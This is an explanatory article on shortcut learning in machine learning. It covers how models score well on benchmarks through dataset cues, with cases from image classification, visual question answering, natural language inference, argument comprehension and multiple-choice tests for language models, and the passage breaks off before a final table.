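# Shortcut learning: how models score well on benchmarks without the intended ability

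## What a shortcut is and why an ordinary test set misses it

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gets right answers from a pattern in its data instead of from the ability its makers intended. The pattern happens to accompany the right answer in the examples at hand, so the model scores well until someone tests it on examples that lack the pattern. An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them and then fail on a cow on a beach. Researchers have found the same failure in programs that read X-rays and programs that judge arguments. They have documented it most fully in visual question answering, where models answered questions about a picture largely from the wording of the question.

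A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, not from rules a programmer wrote. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the correct answer, called a label. Developers give most of the examples, the training set, to a learning algorithm, which adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. They hold back the rest, the test set, until training is over. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or inputs with known answers that many groups use to score and compare their models.

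### What a random split carries over

Holding examples back guards against memorisation, because a model that had only stored the training answers would do badly on new examples. The usual way to choose which examples to hold back is to shuffle the whole collection and split it. *Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance* (2022) describes this design as standard, with, for example, 70% of the data going to training, and Larson and Shah (2026) still call the random split the default in *Splytters*.

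The statistical reason for shuffling is that it makes the test examples "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.) with the training examples, meaning that both sets come from the same source by the same sampling procedure. According to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), an i.i.d. test supports a guarantee about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The guarantee doesn't extend to data from anywhere else, and the test doesn't show how the model arrives at its answers.

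Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets preserves its accidental correlations in both. Suppose an irrelevant cue matches the label in 95% of a collection of 10,000 photographs. If 7,000 photographs are randomly assigned to training and 3,000 to testing, the cue will match the label in about 95% of each set, and rarely will either differ from that by more than a point. A model that uses only the cue will therefore score about 95% on the test. A larger test set from the same random split would only estimate that misleading score more precisely.

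A random split can overstate a model's performance, and testing the same type of model on a different split can show by how much. Larson and Shah trained simple classifiers on several text datasets, dividing each dataset in different ways. On TREC, a collection of questions to sort by type, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) was 87.2% after a random split. It fell by 36.1 points when they made the training and test questions as dissimilar as possible. Control splits that kept the two sets similar changed accuracy by half a point at most. The drop doesn't prove that the classifiers used a shortcut, since a classifier may fail on an unfamiliar kind of question simply because it has seen too few examples. It does show that the 87.2% measured performance on questions much like the training questions. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) similarly found that random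 splits consistently overestimated performance across a range of language tasks, and that even deliberately biased splits often did.

### Stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of the problem. It groups failures from several fields as cases of shortcut learning, and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. The paper illustrates this with an example small enough to analyze completely.

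The task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training set has 4,000 images, half stars and half moons, each showing one shape on a canvas 200 pixels square. The stars are always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons are always in the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller than the stars. So a model could label every training image correctly using any one of at least three features: shape, number of white pixels, or location.

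Geirhos and colleagues trained a neural network on these images. It had three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The network reached 100% accuracy in training and easily sorted new images with the same layout. On 2,000 test images in which either shape could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

That number indicates fairly clearly that the model was classifying by location. Any shape placed at random lands in a "star" quarter about half the time, so a model that uses location should be right on about half the images. A model that used shape would have scored as well as before, and so would one that counted white pixels, because the stars were still larger than the moons.

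Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the same images. It applied the same small filters all over the image and averaged the results over all positions, which left it little means of using location. It scored 100% both in training and on the relocated shapes. This doesn't show that it had learned shape, because counting pixels would also have earned 100%. Separating the two rules would require images with shapes of randomised sizes.

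An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data. The main limitation of such tests, as the convolutional network shows, is that each exposes only the rules that depend on what it changes. Larson and Shah found a real case with SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. In one of their splits, the two parts were so different that a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly, but the model's accuracy didn't drop. The sentences differed mainly in length, averaging about 7 words in one part and 15 in the other, and the model handled short and long sentences about equally well.

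### Shortcuts and overfitting

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested sets. The largest contains all possible rules, including useless ones. The second contains the training solutions, which get the training data right. The third contains the i.i.d. solutions, which also get an i.i.d. test right. The smallest contains the intended solution, the rule that people had in mind when they set the task, which also works on out-of-distribution tests. A shortcut is an i.i.d. solution that is not the intended one.

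Here is how five possible rules for the stars and moons fare:

| Rule | Training images | New images, same layout | Location randomised | Size randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Look the image up in a stored list of training images | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by location | works | works | fails | works |
| Count white pixels | works | works | works | fails |
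| Go by shape | works | works | works | works |

The lookup rule is an extreme case of overfitting, where a model fits its training examples and little else. An overfitted rule is a training solution but not an i.i.d. solution, so its accuracy is high in training and low on the test set. Test sets are meant to detect this gap. Classifying by location produces no gap, so a developer who looked only at the first two columns of results, which cover training images and new images of the same layout, would have no grounds for preferring shape to either of the alternatives.

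People often confuse shortcut learning with overfitting, so a developer who has ruled out overfitting may think the work is done. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* separates the two in discussing software meant to predict which mutations drive cancer. It describes the problem as "not one of overfitting", because a model can use confounders in the data (features that go along with the label but aren't part of the mechanism of interest) to look better on both the training set and the test set.

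An i.i.d. test can miss a shortcut in two ways. In the star-and-moon case, the shortcut and the intended solution score equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good test scores. They found that runs identical except for the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, can learn different shortcuts. In other cases, the shortcut scores higher than the intended solution. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. A doctor's judgement may rest on information that isn't in the photograph, so a model that uses the ink can score higher than any model that looks only at skin, and it would then be the one selected by test score.

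### An opportunity and a learner that takes it

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two conditions. First, the data must contain a feature that predicts the label but isn't what the task is about. This often happens without any mistake in collecting the data. Cows do stand on grass, so a faithful collection of cow photographs will reflect that. Second, the model must base its decision rule on that feature. A model that learns only to tell classes apart can use any feature that suffices, and the task doesn't require it to combine that feature with the others that define a cow.

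The star-and-moon experiment separates these conditions. Both networks had the same 4,000 images, so both could have used location, but only the fully connected network did. *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient based on the paper, points out that location and shape are both valid solutions under the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect a network to use shape rather than location. Which solution training tends to settle on depends on the architecture and the learning process as much as on the data.

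### Who decides what was intended

Nothing in the training images marks shape as the right answer. People bring that expectation. If the task had been to sort the same 4,000 images by which diagonal the object lies on, location would be the intended solution and shape the shortcut, even though the images and labels would be the same.

The same holds for realistic data. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) discuss a photograph of a person posing with a caught fish, labeled "tench" (a kind of fish) in ImageNet, a large image benchmark. Someone describing the photograph to a friend would probably start with the person. But ImageNet has no label for anglers, so the person counts as irrelevant, and a model that uses the person to predict the label is taking a shortcut.

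Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers call a correlation "spurious", the usual term for the kind of regularity a shortcut exploits. In statistics the word means non-causal, but only 4% of the papers relied on causation. The most common reason, given in 44%, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it was harmful (28%), or that a human would not use it (18%); a paper could give several reasons. These criteria can disagree. For example, the height of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon's phase, so neither causes the other, but one could still predict tides from moonlight fairly well on new data.

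*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines one as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on the whole training domain and has a shorter description. That covers many cases, but Geirhos and colleagues don't require the description to be shorter, and their own example shows why one might hesitate to. A network that classifies by location has to combine horizontal and vertical position, since neither predicts anything alone. Whether that rule is shorter than counting pixels depends on the language used to describe them.

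People who judge a rule by whether it generalises must still decide which new data should count. No rule works on every conceivable distribution, as Bell and Wang point out, so requiring complete generality would make every rule a shortcut. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) studies a model with one stable feature and one shortcut feature, and shows that the same trained model can fail on one new dataset but not on another. When the shortcut's average correlation with the label in training exceeds a threshold, the learned rule switches to the shortcut. On new data, that rule does worse than the stable one only if the correlation there is below the threshold, and worse than chance if the correlation has reversed.

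This is why an out-of-distribution test needs more than strange inputs. Geirhos and colleagues ask that it differ clearly from the training data and have a well-defined intended solution. White noise differs clearly from photographs, but there is no right answer to what it depicts. They also ask that most current models struggle with the test, though this is more to avoid wasted effort than a logical requirement.

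### Older names, and two animals

Researchers described shortcut learning under other names before the term existed. Machine-learning researchers wrote about "dataset bias", educationalists about "surface learning" by pupils who memorise for the exam, and psychologists who study animals about "unintended cue learning". Geirhos and colleagues give an example from animal research. Rats appeared to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story is thinly documented, because the paper's only source is a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019. According to The Gradient, the laboratory was in Oxford.

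The case of Clever Hans is much better documented. Hans was a horse in Germany who, in the early 1900s, seemed to read, count and do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him by varying what the questioner knew. *Clever Hans*, Pfungst's report, published in English in 1911, records that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. With large blinders on, Hans was right 89% of the time if he could see the questioner and 6% if he couldn't. Questioners were jerking their heads slightly upward, without realising it, when the taps reached the right number. More demonstrations with a knowledgeable questioner in plain view would only have added to the horse's record of success. Pfungst found the shortcut by also testing Hans when nobody present knew the answer.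 An out-of-distribution test does the same for a model by breaking the usual link between a cue and the right answer.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found a similar case in machine learning. They compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, and both had excellent test accuracy. They then used a method that marks the pixels a decision depends on. To recognize horses, one classifier, a neural network, relied on the horse and rider. The other, built on an older technique, relied mostly on a source tag that appeared in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures and had gone unnoticed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, that classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

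## Answering questions about images from the question alone

In visual question answering, a model is given an image and a written question about it, such as "How many bikes are there?" Models could score well on this task without the image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the task in *VQA* as a harder test than writing captions. A model could already produce a reasonable caption from a rough idea of the scene and some statistics about word order, and the researchers expected specific questions to require more. Their dataset, also called VQA, became one of the most widely used for the task.

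### Making and scoring VQA v1

The first version of the dataset, VQA v1, uses 204,721 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes containing several objects. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write three questions about each photograph, for a total of 614,163. They also added 50,000 clip-art scenes with 150,000 more questions.

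The researchers knew that people might write questions that need no picture, so they told workers to ask only questions that require the image. The instructions described a smart robot that could already recognise objects, scenes and facial expressions, and workers were asked to stump it with a question that any human could easily answer by looking. In pilot runs the researchers had also tried a toddler and an alien, but workers wrote the most interesting questions for the robot.

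Ten other workers then answered each question with the image in front of them, usually in a single word. Since people may disagree over whether a wall is "white" or "tan", the score depends on how many of the ten gave the model's answer. If *n* people gave it, the basic formula is

accuracy = min(*n*/3, 1).

The scoring program leaves out each of the ten people in turn and averages the ten results, which keeps machine scores comparable with human ones. Suppose three people gave the model's answer. Leaving out one of those three gives two matches, which score 2/3, and leaving out any of the other seven gives three matches, which score 1. The average is (3 × 2/3 + 7 × 1)/10, or 90%. Similarly, one match scores 30%, two score 60%, and four or more score 100%.

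This rule allows for honest disagreement, but it also raises the scores of programs that guess. When people split six to four between "no" and "yes", both answers get full marks. "Yes" made up 58.83% of the answers to yes/no questions, but a program that always answered "yes" scored 70.81% on them.

### What the wording gives away

A language prior is what the wording of a question alone reveals about its likely answer. VQA v1 had strong language priors. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". A program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without using the rest of the question, scores 87% on those questions.

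Some priors only reflect facts about the world. Most bananas are yellow, so anyone can answer "What color is the banana?" fairly confidently. But general knowledge gives little reason to expect "tennis" as the answer to a "what sport" question. People scored 17.86% when Agrawal, Lu and colleagues had them answer the "what sport" questions without the images. A model trained on the questions alone scored 37.96%, close to what it would get by always answering "tennis". The model had learned something specific to this dataset that outsiders could not have known.

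Many of the "yes" priors come from how people wrote the questions. Workers saw the photograph while they wrote, so they usually asked about things that were in it. In VQA v1, for example, the answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time. Goyal and colleagues credit *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) with identifying this "visual priming bias".

Workers were told to ask only questions that require the image, but this did not stop models from guessing answers from the question alone. A worker who sees a clock tower and asks whether there is one has followed the instruction, because nobody could be certain of the answer without looking. Yet the question is still evidence that the picture contains a clock tower, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of questions can learn to use such evidence.

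The same habit among question writers can also make "no" the more likely answer. Zhang and colleagues examined yes/no questions about VQA's clip-art scenes, and 22 of those in their test set began "are there leaves on". Answering "no" to all of them scored 98.18%. Many scenes had trees in full leaf, but people didn't ask about those. The clip-art library created other priors. It had no rain, so the answer to "is it raining?" was always "no".

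How often "yes" is the right answer depends on how the question is worded, so the average across a whole dataset understates how well a model can do without the image. The answer is "yes" for 98% of questions that begin "Is there a clock", but "no" for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing". On a test with equal numbers of these two kinds, always answering "yes" would be right 64.5% of the time, while giving the more common answer for each opening would be right 83.5% of the time.

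For the clip-art questions, Zhang and colleagues built a program that answered each question with the most common training answer for its first four words. It scored 75.11%, against 68.67% for always answering "yes". A neural network given only the question scored 78.90%. Their best network with access to the scene scored 79.20%. Another, given a description of the whole scene, scored 78.49%, slightly below the question-only network.

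### Scores with and without the image

Question-only models had already done well on DAQUAR, an older and much smaller dataset. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) calls it the first dataset designed as a benchmark for the task. DAQUAR has 1,449 images of indoor scenes, with some questions generated from templates and others written by five annotators. In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) trained one network on the human-written questions with the images and another on the questions alone. The first scored 19.43% and the second 17.15%, so the images added 2.28 points. On a reduced test of 297 questions, the best scores were 34.68% with images and 32.32% without, a difference of seven questions.

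Both networks' scores are low, but an earlier system scored only 7.86% on the full test, even though it had correct labels for the objects in the images. People who answered without the images scored 7.86% or 7.34% (the paper's text and table differ), while people who saw the images scored 50.20%. The question-only network therefore scored more than twice as high as people who didn't see the images, presumably because it could learn from the training set what DAQUAR's annotators tended to ask about and how they phrased their answers.

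VQA v1 had about fifty times as many questions. The baseline network that Agrawal, Lu and colleagues built for it turns the photograph into a list of numbers, using a network that has already learned to recognise objects. It turns the question into a list of the same length, multiplies the two lists number by number, and passes the result to a classifier that picks one of the 1,000 most common answers. The question-only version simply leaves out the image. They reported these scores, in per cent, with people and programs tested on different portions of the test set:

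| Who or what answered | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Most common answer for the question's opening words | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| People, question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| Network, question only | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Network, question and image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| People, question and image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

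People who answered without seeing the images scored low, which the researchers reasonably took as a sign that the questions required vision. But those scores measured only how well people could do with common sense. The question-only network, which had also learned patterns in the dataset, beat them by almost ten points.

The image added 7.36 points to the network's overall score, but only 2.09 points on both yes/no and number questions. On number questions, the network with the image scored one point higher than a rule that used only the opening words. In a simpler version of the network, adding the image lowered the score on "how many" questions from 43.78% to 40.33%, but raised it on "what sport" questions from 37.96% to 81.12%. A plausible reason is that the image features summarised the whole scene, which is enough to recognise a tennis court but not to count zebras. The "how many"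 questions also had more effect on the overall score, because they made up about 10% of the test, while "what sport" questions made up less than 1%.

Goyal and colleagues later trained several models on the VQA v1 training set and scored them on its validation set. Always giving the most common answer scored 27.38%. A question-only model scored 48.21%, and a simple model of similar design that also used the image scored 54.40%. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, an annual competition on the dataset, scored 60.36%.

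Adding the image to the simple model therefore gained 6.19 points, and the question-only model reached 89% of the resulting score. The challenge winner scored 12.15 points more than the question-only model, which reached 80% of the winner's score. The winner's gain is harder to interpret because the two models differed in more than the image. For example, the winner could choose among 3,000 answers, while the simple model had 1,000. Both percentages also include the points a model would get by always answering "yes". The winner scored 32.98 points above that baseline and the question-only model scored 20.83, so the image and all the other improvements together account for a little over a third of the winner's points above the baseline.

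### Answers that hardly changed

A question-only score doesn't measure what a model does when it also has the image. To study this, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh varied the inputs to three trained models in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016). One was a simple model like the baseline above. The other two, including the winner of the 2016 challenge, used attention, meaning that they gave more weight to some regions of the image than to others.

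The researchers gave the models the full image and the opening words of the question, then added words until the question was complete. By halfway through the question, the simple model had settled on its final answer for 40% of the questions, the attention model for 49% and the winner for 45%. For "How many different directions are the benches facing?", the simple model answered "2" after the words "How many" and kept that answer to the end. The listed answer was "3", but "2" still earned 90%, which under the scoring rule means that three of the ten people had given it.

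Settling on an answer early is sometimes reasonable. The words "What type of surface" are enough to show what a question is about, and the simple model, which had the image throughout, correctly answered "grass" at that point. Early settling is therefore weaker evidence against the models than it may seem. The simple model's score with the image and no question is stronger evidence, because it was 24%, less than the model would have scored by always answering "yes".

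In a second experiment, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh kept the question fixed and changed the image, using 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 images. For 56% of these questions, the simple model gave the same answer for at least half the images. The attention model did so for 42% of the questions and the winner for 40%, so the newer designs responded more to the image.

Giving the same answer to a question for different images was often correct. People asked "What covers the ground?" only when the ground was covered with snow, so "snow" was always right. On questions where a model gave one answer for just over half the images, it scored above its own average, by 2 points for the simple model and almost 13 for the winner. The strategy failed on unusual images. The simple model got the colour of green safety cones wrong in one test photograph, and the most similar training questions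 were about orange cones.

### Simple programs that kept up

If much of the score comes from the priors, an elaborate model should have little advantage over a simple one that captures them. *Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering* (2015) describes a model that combines image features with a "bag of words", a record of which words the question contains but not their order. It performed about as well as many recurrent networks, which process the words in sequence. The phrases "red chair left of sofa" and "red sofa left of chair" have the same bag of words, as Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2016) point out in the longer version of *Ask Your Neurons*. Losing that distinction evidently did little to lower scores on the benchmarks of the time.

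In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) worked mainly with Visual7W, a dataset that gives four possible answers to each question, including three wrong answers that people made up. Their program averages the word vectors (lists of numbers representing word meanings) in the question and in one candidate answer, combines the result with image features, and estimates whether that answer is correct. It scored 67.1%, compared with 62.2% for the best earlier system.

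Without the image, the program scored 58.5%. Given only the candidate answers, it still scored 52.9%, where guessing would give 25%. An earlier network given both the question and the image had scored 52.1%. The right answers must have differed from the made-up ones in ways the program could learn.

As with VQA, how much the image helped depended on the type of question. On counting questions, the full program scored 56% and the version without images scored 55%. On questions about what someone was doing, the scores were 77% and 63%. The image added only 4 points on "why" questions, some of which are easy to guess without it. For example, one question is why the ground is white, and the choices are snow, sand, stones and concrete.

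Jabri and colleagues also trained the program on VQA and tested it on Visual7W. Accuracy fell from 58.5% to 41.1% without images and from 67.1% to 53.8% with them, so the image added 12.7 points rather than 8.6. This suggests that a good part of what the program learned from the text was specific to one dataset, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

### The dataset and the models

The question-only scores show that a program could score at least 48% on VQA v1 without any images, and a better question-only program might score higher. They don't show whether models that are given the images use them, so a model that answers "2" for a picture of two zebras may have counted the zebras.

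Models largely ignored the image in earning their points on VQA v1, but how much they used it depended on the kind of question. On number questions, people who saw the image scored 83% and the baseline network scored 37%, about what answer priors alone would give, so the network can't have been counting to any useful extent. On "what sport" questions, the image more than doubled the model's score, so the model was plainly using it there.

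The reason so many different designs scored similarly is less clear. Jabri and colleagues suggest that the best models may have been those that exploited the dataset best, or that all of them were too weak for the task and reached the same limit. Scores on VQA v1 can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that can't count and a model that never needed to will both answer "2". Both explanations may be right. Either way, the benchmark ranked models poorly. Jabri and colleagues observed that some seemingly better models scored worse because they captured the dataset's biases less well, and Goyal and colleagues note that only 0.15 points separated the top four entries in the 2016 challenge on yes/no questions.

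Not everyone treated the priors as a defect. Malinowski and colleagues wrote in 2016 that learning them could be seen as learning common sense. That would explain the prior that bananas are yellow, but not the tennis prior. It also doesn't explain why question-only models beat people who answered without seeing the images, since those people had plenty of common sense. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh's description seems better. They write that the behaviour they found was in some sense "correct", because training is meant to capture the dataset's statistics, which this behaviour reflected. It only becomes clear whether a model can do anything else when the usual answer to a question is no longer the right one, as in the later datasets VQA v2 and VQA-CP.

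## Cues left by question writers in text benchmarks

The question writers for VQA v1 could see the photographs, and their wording revealed some of what was in them. Text benchmarks have a similar weakness when someone writes part of an example already knowing the intended answer. Researchers call a cue left in this way an annotation artefact, whether a person or a program wrote the example.

Researchers have studied the cues left by question writers most closely in natural language inference, which many regarded as a general test of whether a program understands language. A model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to choose one of three labels: "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither.

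### Guessing without the premise

Here are three hypotheses from SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs. All three go with the same premise, and each has a different label:

- There are at least three people on a loading dock.
- A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family.
- A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks.

A reader can guess the labels without the premise. The first sentence is probably the entailment, because a phrase as vague as "at least three people" is hard to get wrong. The second gives a motive, which a short description of a scene would rarely confirm or rule out, so it is probably neutral. The third denies something, presumably in the premise, so it is probably the contradiction. All three guesses are right for the actual premise: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

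This works because of how the dataset was made. According to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), about 2,500 crowd workers wrote hypotheses for SNLI. They saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and had to write a hypothesis for each label. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) describes much the same method for MultiNLI, a later dataset whose premises include text from fiction, letters and telephone conversations. This method kept the three labels about equally common, so always giving the same one scores only about 35%. But workers also had to invent a false sentence, a true one and an uncertain one over and over, and they fell into habits.

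In 2018 two groups measured how much those habits gave away, by training classifiers that saw only the hypothesis. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple program that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network. Their accuracies, in per cent, were close:

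| Dataset | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Some cues are single words. Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word in SNLI's hypotheses appeared with each label. All 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of those containing "sleeping", since a quick way to contradict a caption about someone doing something is to say the person is asleep. "Tall" appeared with the neutral label 93% of the time. "Instrument", which can replace "guitar" without making a caption false, appeared with entailment 90% of the time.

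No single word accounts for much of the score. Each of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of contradictions in SNLI appeared in at most 3.2% of contradictions. The classifiers did well by combining many small cues, including length. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailments had 7 or fewer. Workers apparently made many entailments just by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailments, every word came from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

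SNLI's instructions to writers may have encouraged some of these cues. They used the example of two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the sample entailment. "Animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most typical of entailments in the dataset.

Gururangan and colleagues point out that the problem is how the examples are distributed. None of these sentences is a mistake, as with the clock-tower questions in VQA v1.

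Gururangan and colleagues also tested how much models that saw both sentences depended on artefacts. They divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. That's plausible, although the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. The model must also have used the premise, because 72.7% is more than twice the score expected from guessing.

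### Datasets that people did not write to order

If the workers' habits caused the cues, datasets made in other ways should have fewer of them. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and the evidence is mixed. The hypothesis-only model did no better than always guessing the most common label on four datasets whose makers had edited existing sentences to produce the hypotheses. It beat that baseline on the other six, by the widest margin on SNLI.

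In two of those six, programs left cues too. In one, called FN+, a program replaced single words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences. Poliak and colleagues checked 200 of the dataset's sentences by hand. Of the sentences the model had correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

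In the other, SPR, the hypotheses are statements such as "Experts were sentient". The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, which beat the best published result for a model given both premise and hypothesis (80.6%). It could rely on facts about the world, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, and it resembles the prior that bananas are yellow. Such knowledge isn't wrong, but it shouldn't raise scores on a benchmark meant to test inference from a premise.

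Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't remove the cues either. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), researchers trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI's human-written hypotheses. It scored 72% on other hypotheses from SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. GPT-4 evidently used many of the same cues as the crowd workers, and seems to have used them more consistently.

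### The word "not" in arguments

Artefacts can also account for nearly all of a model's apparent ability. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a benchmark in which each item has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants. A warrant is an unstated assumption that links a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that all other search engines do redirect to Google, which would make the reason support the opposite claim.

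*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the benchmark, tested a program that compared the probability of each warrant's wording. The program did no better than chance on the test set, and the paper concluded that the task "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases".

Then BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, came close to human performance. Its best score in Niven and Kao's 20 training runs was 77.0%, while people without training in the task averaged 79.8%. This was surprising because nobody had given BERT the background knowledge about search engines and monopolies that the items seem to require.

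Niven and Kao looked at the items that were easy for BERT and found that the word "not" was a cue to the right answer. In 64% of all items, only one of the two warrants contained "not", and that warrant was the right one 61% of the time. This cue, now their best-known example, can't explain much of BERT's score by itself. On the test set it pointed to the right warrant only 52% of the time, so a program that used it where it could and guessed elsewhere would have scored about 52%. BERT must have been combining it with many other cues.

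Niven and Kao found better evidence by training and testing BERT on the warrants alone. The best run scored 71.2%, even though there is no argument to complete without a claim or a reason. Adding the reason brought the best run to 75.0%, and adding the claim instead brought it to 73.2%. Niven and Kao add these gains of about four and two points to the 71% to account for the whole 77%, which by their reckoning leaves nothing to attribute to understanding. That sum is less reliable than it looks because it uses only the best runs. With either the reason or the claim added, the median run scored lower than the median run on warrants alone.

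In their next experiment, they added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the right answer switched. When the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, for example, the right warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is then right in one item and wrong in the other, so its wording alone doesn't indicate the right answer. They trained BERT on the original items and tested it on this mirrored set. The best run scored 53.3%, and the median was 50.5%.

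A model that uses only the warrants must score 50% on the mirrored set. BERT was also given the reasons and claims, so it could have scored much higher if it had learned how warrants connect them. Niven and Kao conclude that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That seems right for BERT after 1,210 training examples, but the result is little evidence of what later models can do.

### Multiple-choice tests without the question

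BERT and the inference classifiers could learn the test writers' habits from hundreds or thousands of training examples. A large language model usually takes a benchmark without such training, given only a question, some answer options and perhaps a few solved examples. One might expect this to remove the problem.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the answer options without the question. They used three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest gain was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a program wrote the wrong ones,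 so the model may have been able to tell them apart by style alone.

Balepur and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the benchmarks by giving them each question with four identical options, or with blank ones. Only a model that had memorised the answer letter could do well, and none did much better than the baseline. The researchers also had models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they were shown all the options together, so they were probably comparing the options, perhaps by picking the odd one out.

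Models could sometimes work out the missing question from the answer options. Balepur and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 to invent a question to fit the options and then answer it. They examined 43 ARC items where it had chosen the right answer and its invented question made sense, and in 42% of them the invented question had the same meaning as the real one. Recovering the question and answering it takes some of the knowledge that the benchmark is supposed to test, so these right answers may not come from shortcuts alone.

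Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, give an example of a question that a model could answer from the options alone, either by a shortcut or by inferring what was asked. The options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also notice that the other three don't degrade, guess that the question is about recycling, and choose the soda can for the intended reason. Their tool therefore reports a shortcut only if models find the answer from the options but fail to reconstruct the question. It flagged 21% of the questions on one of the 12 benchmarks they audited. Its judgements matched human ones 82% of the time, so the rate is approximate.

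Prompting a model with the options shows what it happens to notice. Training a model on the options shows more of what is there to find. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without ever seeing a question, and tested it on items it hadn't trained on:

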